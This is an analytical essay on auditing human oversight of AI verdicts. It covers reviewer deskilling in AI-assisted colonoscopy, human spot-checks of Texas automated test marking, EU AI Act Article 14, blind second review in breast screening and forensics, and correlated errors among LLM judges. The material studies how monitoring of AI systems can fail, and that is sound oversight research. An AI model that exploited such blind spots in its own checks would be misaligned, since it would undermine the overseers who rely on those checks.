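The same problem affects one of Jain and colleagues' main results. They tested a method that used the AI's verdict where the AI was confident and the majority verdict of several people on the other 280 sentences. It was 91.3% accurate with evidence-assisted people and 89.3% accurate with unaided people. But the unaided ratings came from the first wave, and the assisted ones came from a later experiment open to people who had already practised. When both groups worked during the third wave, accuracy was 90.5% with assistance and 90.3% without. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the earlier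 two-point gain, and it could account for most of it.

Practice may not explain all of the improvement between waves. The third wave was open to the whole pool, so different people may have taken part, and some had gained experience on other teams' fact-checking tasks. This hardly matters for an audit, because a change in staff makes an old baseline just as misleading as a change in skill.

### When unaided reviewers get worse

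Reviewers can also lose skill. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these, called adenomas, can become cancer. Nobody knows how many adenomas a doctor misses in ordinary practice, so clinics track the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. A trial then under way switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the records included unaided examinations by doctors who also worked with AI. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

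| Period and type of examination | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Once the AI was in use, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with it and 22.4% without. The AI seems to help when compared with this concurrent baseline, but even with it doctors did worse than in the months before it arrived, when they found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. Of these differences, only the fall in the unaided rate from 28.4% to 22.4% is statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials of such systems may have exaggerated their benefit, because the doctors in the comparison groups had also become used to AI.

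It is much less certain whether the AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations almost doubled. The mix of patients also changed, though the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They had no data on how long doctors spent looking, and busy doctors may look less carefully. The largest falls occurred at the two centres with the highest initial rates, where some decline was likely by chance. Doctors found large or otherwise advanced adenomas about as often as before.

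Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. But their experience also makes it surprising that a few months with AI could erode skills built over decades. Perhaps the doctors could still find adenomas as well as before, but had become less attentive when the AI was off. An unaided audit would record more misses whether they had lost skill or become less attentive.

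Other specialists have read the evidence differently. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. An editorial on a different set of colonoscopy data, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, found signs that doctors learn from working with AI. In a letter responding to the Polish study under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors redirect their attention when a machine takes over part of a task, which becomes unsafe only if hospitals let the unaided skill lapse. They recommended auditing performance with and without AI as separate measures. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

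### Telling lost skill from harder items

Even if the Polish result turns out to have another cause, it exposes a gap in what a concurrent baseline can show. Suppose an audit produces these figures a year apart:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Faults missed with the assistant | 15% | 15% |
| Faults missed unaided | 20% | 28% |
| Measured benefit of the assistant | 5 points | 13 points |

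The assistant's measured benefit has more than doubled, and the figure is correct in the sense that switching the assistant off now would raise the share of faults missed by 13 percentage points. But assisted reviewers still miss 15% of faults, so assisted review has not improved. If the reviewers have lost skill, the organisation has only become more dependent on the assistant.

A more favourable explanation is that the faults have become harder to find, perhaps because the chatbot under review now makes subtler mistakes. In that case the reviewers are as skilled as before, and the assistant has kept the results steady on more difficult work.

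The organisation can distinguish between these explanations by keeping an archive of old items with known answers. When it introduces the assistant, it sets aside a large random selection of items and has experts settle the answers. Each year, unaided reviewers judge a fresh random batch from the archive, mixed in with their other unaided work. The batches should be equally difficult on average, so any large change in the results comes from the reviewers. If they miss 28% of the archived faults in the second year, up from 20% in the first, they have got worse. If they still miss 20% of the archived faults but miss 28% of the new ones, the new items are harder.

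Each batch must contain items the reviewers haven't seen, because people remember items and can learn the answers. An archive also ages, so it can't measure how well reviewers find new kinds of faults. It supplements the current audit sample but doesn't replace it. If staff have left or joined, the evaluator should also check whether the individual reviewers who were there throughout have changed.

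Jain and colleagues' sentences worked somewhat like an archive. Raters judged the same 1,918 sentences in the first and third waves, so easier sentences can't explain their improvement, though some raters may have seen a sentence before. The Polish centres had different patients in each period and no such archive. Recorded examinations could be used to test how well people spot adenomas on a screen, but not how well they move the camera to bring adenomas into view.

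### The cost of withholding help

In a split sample, reviewers judge some items without a tool that may help them. If the assistant lowers the miss rate from 20% to 15%, reviewers will miss about 50 more faults for every 1,000 faulty items they judge without it. That might be acceptable when they are checking dates in chatbot answers, but it is much harder to defend when they are screening for cancer.

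Adding an unaided reviewer largely removes the objection, because every item still gets its assisted review and the assisted verdict is the official result by default. If the unaided reviewer reports a fault that the assisted one passed, ignoring it to keep the experiment clean would be wrong, so an expert settles the disagreement and corrects the official result if necessary. The analysis must still use the original assisted verdict, because using the corrected one would hide the misses that the audit is meant to count.

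Each audit item needs a second review. This unassisted review may take less time than an assisted one, since every form of assistance that Jain and colleagues tested in the second wave slowed raters down, probably by giving them more to read.

The solution doesn't work for every job. A doctor who finds an adenoma during a colonoscopy usually removes it, so a second examination couldn't find it, and few patients would want one. In colonoscopy, the case for withholding AI depends on how certain its benefit is. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and his co-authors pointed out that AI improved detection in several randomised trials but showed no benefit in many observational studies. Unaided sessions also keep up doctors' skills for days when the system fails, which is one reason van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule them.

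### Human checks on automated marking

The Texas school tests, STAAR, are one of the largest working examples of random human checks on an AI's judgements. An automated engine now marks the short written answers and essays first. According to The Texas Tribune (2024), the state hired about 6,000 temporary markers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the following year. Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) requires people to mark at least 25% of answers and compares this to having a second reader. People mark all the answers in the Spanish-language tests.

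Only part of the 25% is a random sample. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the reading and language arts tests, covers 9.69 million answers, of which people marked 28%. The software picked 9.6% of all answers at random. It sent another 16.4% to people because the engine had low confidence in its mark, and 2.3% because of something unusual, such as unfamiliar vocabulary. Only the randomly chosen answers can show how well the engine performs in general.

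Human markers don't see the engine's mark. A second person marks all of the essays and a quarter of the short answers sent to people. An expert settles any disagreement on a short answer, but only the larger disagreements on essays. In the random sample of short answers, the engine agreed with the final human mark 87.1% of the time, and two human markers agreed with each other 84.8% of the time.

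This doesn't establish that the engine marks better than people. Its makers trained it to reproduce human marks, and it is easier to agree with a final mark that an expert may have corrected than with a single marker's. They also retrained it on part of the random sample, then counted those answers when measuring its performance. On one question for the oldest students, the engine's agreement in the full random sample was 4.6 points below that of two people, close enough to meet the official standard. On answers kept out of the training, the gap was 7.1 points, too large to meet the standard.

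The Texas Education Agency monitors the results daily during marking. Its spokesperson told The Austin Chronicle (*Making the Grade*) that if an engine fails to match human marks well enough, the agency stops the marking, reprograms the engine and has it mark the affected answers again. A critic in the same article worried that people would stop checking over time. Even constant checking of this kind can miss a gradual shift in human marking. Each year's engine learns from that year's human marks, so if markers slowly became stricter, the engine would too, and agreement would stay high. An archive of old answers with settled marks would reveal the change.

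Texas uses its sample to measure the engine, which usually marks alone, and its human markers work without assistance. The sample therefore doesn't measure how often an assistant causes markers to miss problems. To study that, the agency would have to show some markers the engine's mark and compare their work with that of markers who hadn't seen it.

AI developers face a similar problem with AI systems that grade other AI systems' answers. Jain and colleagues note that people still use human judgements to evaluate AI raters. Their results show why people need to check a random selection of an AI's verdicts. In their combined method, people judge only the 280 sentences on which the AI is least confident, and the AI decides the other 1,638 alone. The AI's accuracy figures imply about 236 mistakes in all, of which only about 111 are among the 280. A developer who checked only the uncertain cases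 would therefore miss more than half of the AI's mistakes.

### What Article 14 requires

Few laws deal with any of this. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The current text (European Commission, *Article 14*) also requires providers to enable overseers to understand a high-risk system's limits and to override it.

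Awareness may not be enough to prevent over-reliance. Jain and colleagues warned their raters several times that the AI's verdicts could be wrong, but the raters still followed too many wrong ones. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many faults the overseers miss or to have them judge some items unaided. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance tests can't easily cover the oversight requirement. An unassisted audit sample would at least provide a number to test.

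It isn't obvious who would run an unassisted audit sample. The provider has the duty to enable awareness of over-reliance, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, but over-reliance happens in the workplace of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 14 allows providers to specify oversight measures for deployers to carry out, which could include an audit sample.

The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in listed areas such as employment, education and law enforcement (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). For AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules, they will apply from 2 August 2028 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus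 on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Before a deployer acts on an identification, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. But the rule doesn't require either person to judge without seeing the system's answer, so the same wrong match could mislead them both.

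## Blind and independent second reviews

Article 14 requires two people to verify a biometric match separately, but this doesn't guarantee that their reviews are blind or their errors independent. A second review is *separate* if a different person carries it out, whether or not that person has seen the first verdict. An organisation can make reviews separate by assigning two people, and blind by hiding a verdict on the screen. To find out whether the errors are independent, it has to score both reviewers against a reference standard.

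Many publications call a second review "independent" even when it isn't blind. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, use the word for Dutch double reading in which the second reader knows the first reader's opinion. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, write that two experts assessed each English mammogram independently, although the second could see the first's decision for about two-thirds of the women. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, describe a proficiency test in which a firearms examiner wrongly matched a bullet to a gun and a colleague verified the match "independently, but not blinded". Scurich and Albright want examiners to stop using the phrase "independent verification".

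Second reviews also differ in how blind they are. English screening software can show the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's decision, but a determined second reader could still look in the paper notes. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examines a Scottish service in which the second reader starts blind but can choose to see the first opinion. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening and effect of type and number*, a study of Dutch screening before it went digital, second readers simply tried not to look at the first reader's decision. The choice of items can also reveal a verdict. If a laboratory sends only its reported matches for a second review, the second examiner knows what the first one concluded without seeing the report.

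### How often both reviewers miss a fault

If m1 and m2 are the shares of faults that each reviewer misses, the share that both miss is

joint miss rate = m1 × m2 + covariance

The covariance measures how far the two reviewers' misses fall on the same items. It can be calculated from the correlation r between their misses:

covariance = r × √(m1 × (1 − m1) × m2 × (1 − m2))

When two reviewers' errors are independent (r = 0), the probability that both miss a fault is the product of their individual miss rates. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of faults then both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If the correlation is 0.4, the covariance adds 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 6.4%, so both miss 10.4%.

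If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.4, both will miss 104 out of 1,000 faulty items, compared with 40 if their misses were independent. The second reviewer catches 48% of the faults that the first one missed (96 of 200), instead of the 80% expected under independence.

Blind reviewers can still make correlated errors, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose half of the faults are obvious and each reviewer misses 5% of them, while the other half are subtle and each reviewer misses 35%. Each reviewer then misses 20% of all faults, so if their errors were uncorrelated, both would miss 4%. Instead, both miss 0.25% of the obvious faults and 12.25% of the subtle ones, or 6.25% of all faults.

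### Blind reviewers who share an assistant

A harder case is two reviewers who can't see each other's verdicts but use the same AI assistant. Suppose the assistant misses 20% of faults. Each reviewer misses 10% of the faults that the assistant finds and 60% of those that it misses, and within each of these groups the two reviewers' errors are independent. For 1,000 faulty items, the results are:

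| | Assistant finds the fault (800) | Assistant misses the fault (200) | All faults (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by each reviewer | 80 (10%) | 120 (60%) | 200 (20%) |
| Missed by both | 8 (1%) | 72 (36%) | 80 (8%) |

Each reviewer still misses 20% of faults, but both miss the same 8%, twice the 4% expected if their errors were independent. Of the 80 faults that neither reports, 72 are among the 200 that the assistant missed.

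The obvious remedy is to have one of the two reviewers work without the assistant. How much this helps depends on whether the faults the assistant misses are also hard for people to find. Suppose an unaided reviewer misses 15% of the faults that the assistant would find and 40% of the others, which is again 20% overall. An assisted and an unaided reviewer would then both miss 60 of the 1,000 faults, and two unaided reviewers would both miss 50. Both figures are higher than the 40 expected if the reviewers' misses were independent, but either arrangement is better than having both reviewers use the assistant.

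*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations, in which people who saw a language model's suggested labels chose labels that were distributed more like the model's. They were no faster than people without suggestions, but felt more confident. The model also scored much higher when graded against these labels than against labels from unaided people. The tasks were subjective, so a changed label wasn't necessarily an error. But two annotators who have seen the suggestions may agree with each other, and with the model, simply because the model influenced them both.

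### Blinding in breast screening

The largest comparisons of blind and non-blind second reviews come from breast screening. *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues, 2015) covers 87,487 screening examinations in the south of the Netherlands. The second reader worked blind in alternate months and could see the first reader's decision in the others. The programme referred every woman whom either reader wanted to refer.

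Cooper and colleagues used the records of 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres, where disagreements went to arbitration. The second reader was blind to the first reader's decision for 34% of the women.

| | Netherlands, blind | Netherlands, not blind | England, blind | England, not blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens | 44,491 | 42,996 | 382,490 | 736,701 |
| Women recalled | 3.3% | 2.8% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
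| Cancers found per 1,000 screens | 7.4 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 76% | 82.4% | 82.6% |

In the Netherlands, blinding raised sensitivity by seven percentage points and recalls by about 4.4 per 1,000 women. The difference in cancers found at screening could be due to chance. But interval cancers fell from 2.1 to 1.5 per 1,000 screens, as expected if readers were finding more cancers in time.

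In England, blinding made no detectable difference to sensitivity, and recalls were slightly lower with it. Second readers who could see the first reader's decision seem to have copied some recalls but not passes, which may be the reason. When the first reader recalled a woman, the second disagreed in 38.6% of cases if blind and 33.0% if not. When the first reader passed her, seeing the decision made almost no difference. In Cooper and colleagues' statistical model, second readers wanted to recall 2.33% of such women at a first screen if blind and 2.32% if not.

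In England, if the second reader disagrees with the first reader's decision to recall a woman, the case goes to arbitration, where she may be spared further tests. If the second reader copies the recall, the case usually skips arbitration. Blinding therefore sends more of these cases to arbitration, which can lower the recall rate. In the Dutch study, by contrast, a woman was referred if either reader wanted to refer her, so additional disagreement could only add referrals.

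Later work by the Dutch team supports this explanation. Cooper and colleagues report that the team asked third readers to decide in retrospect whether to recall the women on whom the original readers had disagreed. With this simulated arbitration, the recall rate was lower with blind reading (2.2%) than with non-blind reading (2.3%), a difference in the same direction as in England. Sensitivity was still higher with blind reading (76% against 72.7%), but this difference could be due to chance.

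Arbitration doesn't explain everything, though. In the Dutch programme, a woman referred by the first reader would have been referred even if the second reader hadn't copied the decision. The extra referrals in the blinded months must therefore have come from second readers referring more of the women whom the first reader had passed, or from first readers referring more women themselves. If seeing a pass discouraged Dutch second readers from referring, they behaved differently from the English ones. We can't tell from the overall rates which of these happened.

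Differences between centres may also have affected the English comparison, since 37 of the 43 centres used blind reading for almost all women or almost none. First readers recalled 5.09% of women when the second reader was blind and 5.35% when not, a difference that the second reader's decision can't have caused. The staff or the women may have differed, or first readers may have behaved differently when they knew that a colleague would see their decision. Cooper and colleagues still found fewer recalls with blinding after allowing for differences between centres and readers, and also within the six centres that used both methods, though readers in those six could choose whether to work blind. The Dutch study is less prone to this problem because it switched methods every month within the same region.

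A second review can prevent a miss only when the first reviewer has passed the item, so the second reviewer's response to a pass matters most for catching misses. The English results are reassuring on this point, but they may not apply when the first verdict comes from an AI. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, readers using the AI found far fewer of the cancers it had left unmarked than they had found when working alone.

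The first reader's experience also seems to matter. De Vries and colleagues compared 81 pairs of Scottish readers on 83,265 sets of mammograms. The two readers agreed more when the first was experienced, and less when the second was. This suggests that junior second readers looked at senior colleagues' opinions and deferred to them, because if experienced readers simply made better decisions, their experience should have raised agreement in either position. The records don't show who looked, however. Pairs that agreed more did not find significantly more or fewer cancers, but the study had no data on interval cancers and so couldn't compare how many cancers the pairs missed.

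### Blind verification in forensic science

In forensic laboratories, a second examiner often verifies the first one's conclusion. Forensic scientists call this *blind verification* when the second examiner works blind.

In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) estimated how well blind second review would work for fingerprints. They gave examiners pairs of prints, one like those found at crime scenes and one taken under controlled conditions. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger. The 72 examiners who took part in both rounds of the study wrongly attributed 8.8% of the matching pairs they compared to different fingers.

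The examiners all worked without seeing each other's answers, so Ulery and colleagues could estimate how often another examiner would make the same error on the same pair. They estimated 19%, which means a blind second examiner would have caught about 81% of these errors. Both examiners would have wrongly excluded 1.7% of matching pairs, compared with about 0.8% if their errors had been independent. The joint miss formula gives a correlation of about 0.11, which is low enough for the second examination to remove most of the errors.

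"Caught" includes cases in which the second examiner called the comparison inconclusive or thought the print too poor to compare. Either result would be enough to prompt another look, but not to establish a match. When the original examiners judged the same pairs again about seven months later, they repeated 30% of these errors, so a different examiner is a better check than a second attempt by the same one. The examiners also declared six false matches, and no two examiners made the same one. Six is too few to show how often two examiners would agree on a false match.

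These results come from a test in which nobody saw a colleague's conclusion. *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, a field study of firearms casework, compared blind and non-blind verification. Examiners disagreed about the strength of the evidence for 42.3% of proposed conclusions when the second examiner was blind and for 12.5% when the second examiner was not. The conclusions of higher-status examiners were also more likely to become the final ones.

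The difference is much larger than in breast screening, perhaps because examiners were judging how strong the evidence was, which leaves more room for disagreement than a decision to recall or pass. Scurich and Albright point out that nobody knew the truth in these cases, so the study can't show whether blind verification made the final conclusions more accurate. It does show that high agreement means little if the second examiner has seen the first's conclusion.

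### Does a second AI count as a second reviewer?

AI developers often have one language model judge another's answers, and may add more models as a check. Software can easily keep a second judge blind to the first one's verdicts, and several experiments have tested whether the judges' errors are independent.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, chose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. They were right about 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. An error here is a wrong choice rather than strictly a miss, but the same formula applies. With an 8% error rate, it gives a joint error rate of about 4.8%, compared with 0.6% for independent judges. So when one of these models is wrong, a given other model is also wrong about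 60% of the time. Hossain and colleagues counted shared errors directly and found 7.7 times as many as independent judges would produce.

Using models from different companies may not help much. Across the six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the average correlation was 0.42 for models from different companies and 0.40 for Google's Gemini models with each other. Other studies found a larger benefit. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product descriptions for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 across families, though 0.34 is still far from independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also found more shared errors among models from the same developer, and among more accurate models.

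Hard items don't seem to account for most of the correlation between the leading models. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult smaller models found each item, the correlation barely changed. The leading models may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had a larger panel of nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference standard was the majority answer of 100 people. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

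A common way to summarise such a panel is to calculate how many independent judges would give an equally reliable average:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with Kohli's correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges can't raise that figure above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on similar tasks and got between 2.0 and 2.2 on the same measure. Their other measures, which compare the panel with the full range of human answers, gave figures from 2.3 to 6.5. The effective number therefore depends on what the panel is used for, and it doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right.

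Kohli estimates that ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, roughly twice as many as the AI panel. This comparison probably overstates the human advantage, because Kohli drew the human answers at random from a pool, as if all annotators were interchangeable, and took the reference standard from the same pool.

Pairing a leading model with a much weaker one gives more independent errors, but this is of limited use if the weaker model makes many more of them. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller models whose weights are public. The smaller models, however, were wrong on about 34% of items, compared with 11% for the leading models. According to the joint miss formula, a leading model and a smaller one would both be wrong on about 4.8% of items, only slightly fewer than the 5.5% for two leading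 models. They would also disagree on about 35% of items instead of 11%, leaving much more work for arbitration.

It may also matter whether the second reviewer is asked to check an existing label or to give a new one, a distinction drawn by Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) in *JABER*. Reviewers who share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, may keep approving the same wrong label. A system that treats each approval as independent evidence can then end up with almost complete confidence in that label. Yang and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, a new label can reveal the problem when further approvals can't. The argument resembles the case for blind verification, since a reviewer asked to approve a label already knows the previous answer.

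People and AI systems can also make the same errors without seeing each other's answers. In Shi and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 34.7% of items, and groups of unaided people were wrong on 63.3% of those. Both were therefore wrong on about 22% of all items, compared with about 13% if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was about 0.39, the same as the average among Kohli's nine models. Some questions had several possible wrong answers, so the people and the model could both be wrong and still disagree, and that disagreement would at least bring the item to someone's attention.

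## Double reading in breast screening, with two people and with AI

Coolen and colleagues used breast screening records to count the cancers that a second reader found and the first had missed, across 99,013 examinations in the south of the Netherlands. Two of the programme's 13 radiologists read each set of mammograms, the second without seeing the first one's verdict. The programme recalled a woman if either reader wanted to recall her.

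| | First reader | Added by the second reader | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,928 | 612 | 3,540 |
| Cancers found | 616 | 82 | 698 |
| False alarms | 2,312 | 530 | 2,842 |

The second reader increased the number of cancers found by 13%, or about one more cancer for every 1,200 second readings. There were about 6.5 false alarms for each of these extra cancers, compared with 3.8 for each cancer the first reader found. Of the 612 extra women recalled, 422 needed more imaging but no biopsy. The second reader was also a small expense, since radiologists accounted for less than a tenth of the €66 cost of each examination.

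Over about two years of follow-up, doctors diagnosed another 162 cancers that screening had not found. The first reader had cleared 250 of the 866 women known to have cancer, and the second reader caught 82 of those, about a third. The share must be higher among cancers that a reader could have seen, because most interval cancers leave no visible sign on the earlier mammogram.

The staff who took the mammograms also noted whether they would recall each woman, and both radiologists could see this note. When both radiologists passed a woman whom the staff member would have recalled, a supervising radiologist looked again. This extra check led to 22 more recalls and found six of the 250 cancers.

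It is less clear how much women benefited from the second reader finding 82 more cancers. Of the 61 that were invasive (had grown into surrounding tissue), 59% were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of the first reader's. Low-grade cancers tend to grow slowly, and some would never have harmed the woman in her lifetime. Finding and treating such a cancer is called *overdiagnosis*. But 9 of the 61 were of the highest grade, a slightly larger share than among the first reader's cancers, and 11 had reached the lymph nodes. Overdiagnosis therefore reduces the benefit of a second reader but does not remove it.

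Coolen and colleagues also warn that radiologists may read differently when they know nobody will read after them. A first reader who relies on a colleague to catch mistakes may search less carefully. In that case, the 616 cancers understate what one reader working alone would find, and the 82 overstate what a second reader adds. An organisation that wants to drop its second reviewers has the same problem if all its figures date from when it had them.

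### Rules for combining two verdicts

The number of these extra findings a programme keeps depends on what it does when its readers disagree. It can act on either reader's report, as the Dutch programme did, or require both to report an abnormality. It can also have a third reader decide, or ask the two readers to discuss the case until they agree.

The two reviewers from the earlier example each miss 20% of faults, with a correlation of 0.4 between their misses. Of 1,000 faulty items, 704 are reported by both, 192 by only one, and 104 by neither. Suppose they also judge 10,000 sound items, and each raises 400 false alarms, 100 of them on items the other also flags. When only one of them reports an item, the third reviewer upholds three-quarters of the correct reports and a fifth of the wrong ones.

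| Rule | Faults reported, of 1,000 | False alarms, in 10,000 sound items |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer only | 800 | 400 |
| Either reviewer's report is enough | 896 | 700 |
| Both must report | 704 | 100 |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 848 | 220 |

Arbitration here finds more faults than a single reviewer, with little more than half the false alarms. But it rejects 48 faults that one of the reviewers had correctly reported, and a stricter arbitrator could remove the whole benefit of the second review. When two reviewers are equally good, each finds the faults that both report plus half of those that only one reports. Arbitration therefore finds more faults than a single reviewer only if it upholds more than half of the correct reports made by just one reviewer.

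Arbitrators have good reason to be sceptical when only one reader recommends recall, because most of these recommendations are wrong. Of the 612 women whom only the second Dutch reader wanted to recall, 530 did not have cancer. An arbitrator who dismissed all 612 would have been right 87% of the time but would have missed all 82 cancers.

In the Dutch comparison of blind and non-blind reading, simulated arbitration lowered sensitivity in the blind months by seven points, as much as the programme had gained by blinding its second readers.

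These cancers are easier to trace than most missed cancers because a reader did report them. If the programme keeps the readers' original verdicts, it can follow up the reports that arbitrators dismissed and count how many were correct. If it records only the final decision, it can't distinguish a cancer that arbitrators dismissed from one that nobody noticed.

### An AI as a blind second reader

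Britain has too few radiologists to staff double reading comfortably. In *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*, O'Hare puts the shortfall of clinical radiologists at 29% and reports a forecast of 39% by 2029. One option is for an AI to replace the second reader. A radiologist judges the images without seeing the AI's verdict, the AI judges the same images, and people arbitrate when the two disagree.

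This arrangement weakens the check least. The radiologist reviews without assistance, so the programme can still use its ordinary records to measure how well unaided people perform. The AI's mistakes can't influence the radiologist's verdict, although both may still miss the same cancers.

Google's system seemed to perform well in this role on old British mammograms. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, it detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader. It also recalled more women, 6.5% compared with 5.5%. According to O'Hare, replacing the second reader with the AI reduced the number of readings by 32.1%, from 288,616 to 195,983.

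The saving is well short of half, partly because a person still reads every woman's images and partly because the AI causes more disagreements. Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* (2026) reports that a third expert had to step in more often when one of the two readers was an AI. A second reader is useful because it makes different mistakes from the first, and those differences make some extra arbitration unavoidable.

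Arbitrators then decide which of the AI's extra finds to act on. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), a companion study of 50,000 women at two British centres, 22 readers arbitrated the 8,732 cases that required it. After arbitration, one person and the AI did about as well as two people, within a margin of 5% for sensitivity and specificity. The arbitrators corrected false alarms by the AI, but they also overruled it on some women whose cancers doctors found later, between screenings or at the next one.

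An arbitrator who sees nothing suspicious in the area the AI marked has a reasonable case for dismissing the flag. The AI may offer only a mark and a score, without the explanation a human colleague could give. The study recommends making the tool's assessments easier to explain. A programme could also offer some of the women flagged by the AI an earlier repeat mammogram, instead of recalling them at once or waiting three years, though that would mean more radiation and worry for women who mostly have no cancer.

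### An AI that prompts the reader

Another option is to show the AI's marks to a single radiologist while they read. Screening programmes considered this long before modern AI, using software called *computer-aided detection* (CAD). It marked suspicious areas, and the radiologist decided whether to act on each mark.

Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012), in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, reviewed the research on whether one radiologist with CAD could replace two without it. The software made about two false marks per examination, or about 400 for every mark on a cancer. It caught 98–99% of cancers that appear as tiny calcium deposits, but only 15–20% of cancers found by screening look like this. It caught 75–89% of other kinds, and in some cases as few as 50%. A radiologist who trusted the marks would therefore have been most likely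 to miss the more common kinds.

The best study they found compared the two methods on the same 28,204 British women. One reader with CAD found 198 cancers (7.02 per 1,000 women) and two readers found 199 (7.06 per 1,000), but the reader with CAD recalled more women (3.9% against 3.4%). Both methods found 170 of the same cancers. Double reading found 29 that the reader with CAD missed, and the reader with CAD found 28 that double reading missed.

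CAD may not have caused those 29 misses, since a second pair of unaided readers would also have found a somewhat different set of cancers. Azavedo and colleagues judged the evidence insufficient to show that CAD could replace the second reader. The other three studies in their review had serious weaknesses, such as incomplete follow-up or recall rates far above European limits.

Modern systems raise far fewer false marks. But a programme that replaces the second human reader with software prompts to the first still gets one assisted verdict instead of two unassisted ones, and has no disagreement to send to arbitration.

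### An AI that decides who gets a second reader

In *triage*, the AI rates each woman's images before anyone reads them. One person reads the images if the rating is low, as it is for most women, and two people read them if it is high. The programme avoids most second readings and keeps the rest for the women more likely to have cancer.

The system is weakest when the AI rates a cancer as low risk, because that mistake removes one of the two readers who might have corrected it. If the remaining reader can see the low rating, it may reassure them. The earlier example of two reviewers who share an assistant shows how these effects combine. The assistant misses 200 of 1,000 faults. Of those 200, an unaided reviewer misses 40% and a reviewer who can see the assistant's output misses 60%.

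| | Assistant rates the fault high (800) | Assistant rates the fault low (200) | All faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unaided reviewers | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| Triage with the rating visible | 8 | 120 | 128 |

Triage improves results on the 800 faults that the assistant finds, because two people review them with its help. It does much worse on the other 200, which only one person now reviews. With these miss rates, triage makes no difference to the total number of faults missed when the assistant gives a low rating to about 2.8% of them. The threshold depends on the invented figures, but it shows why an AI needs very high sensitivity before it can decide which items one person may judge alone.

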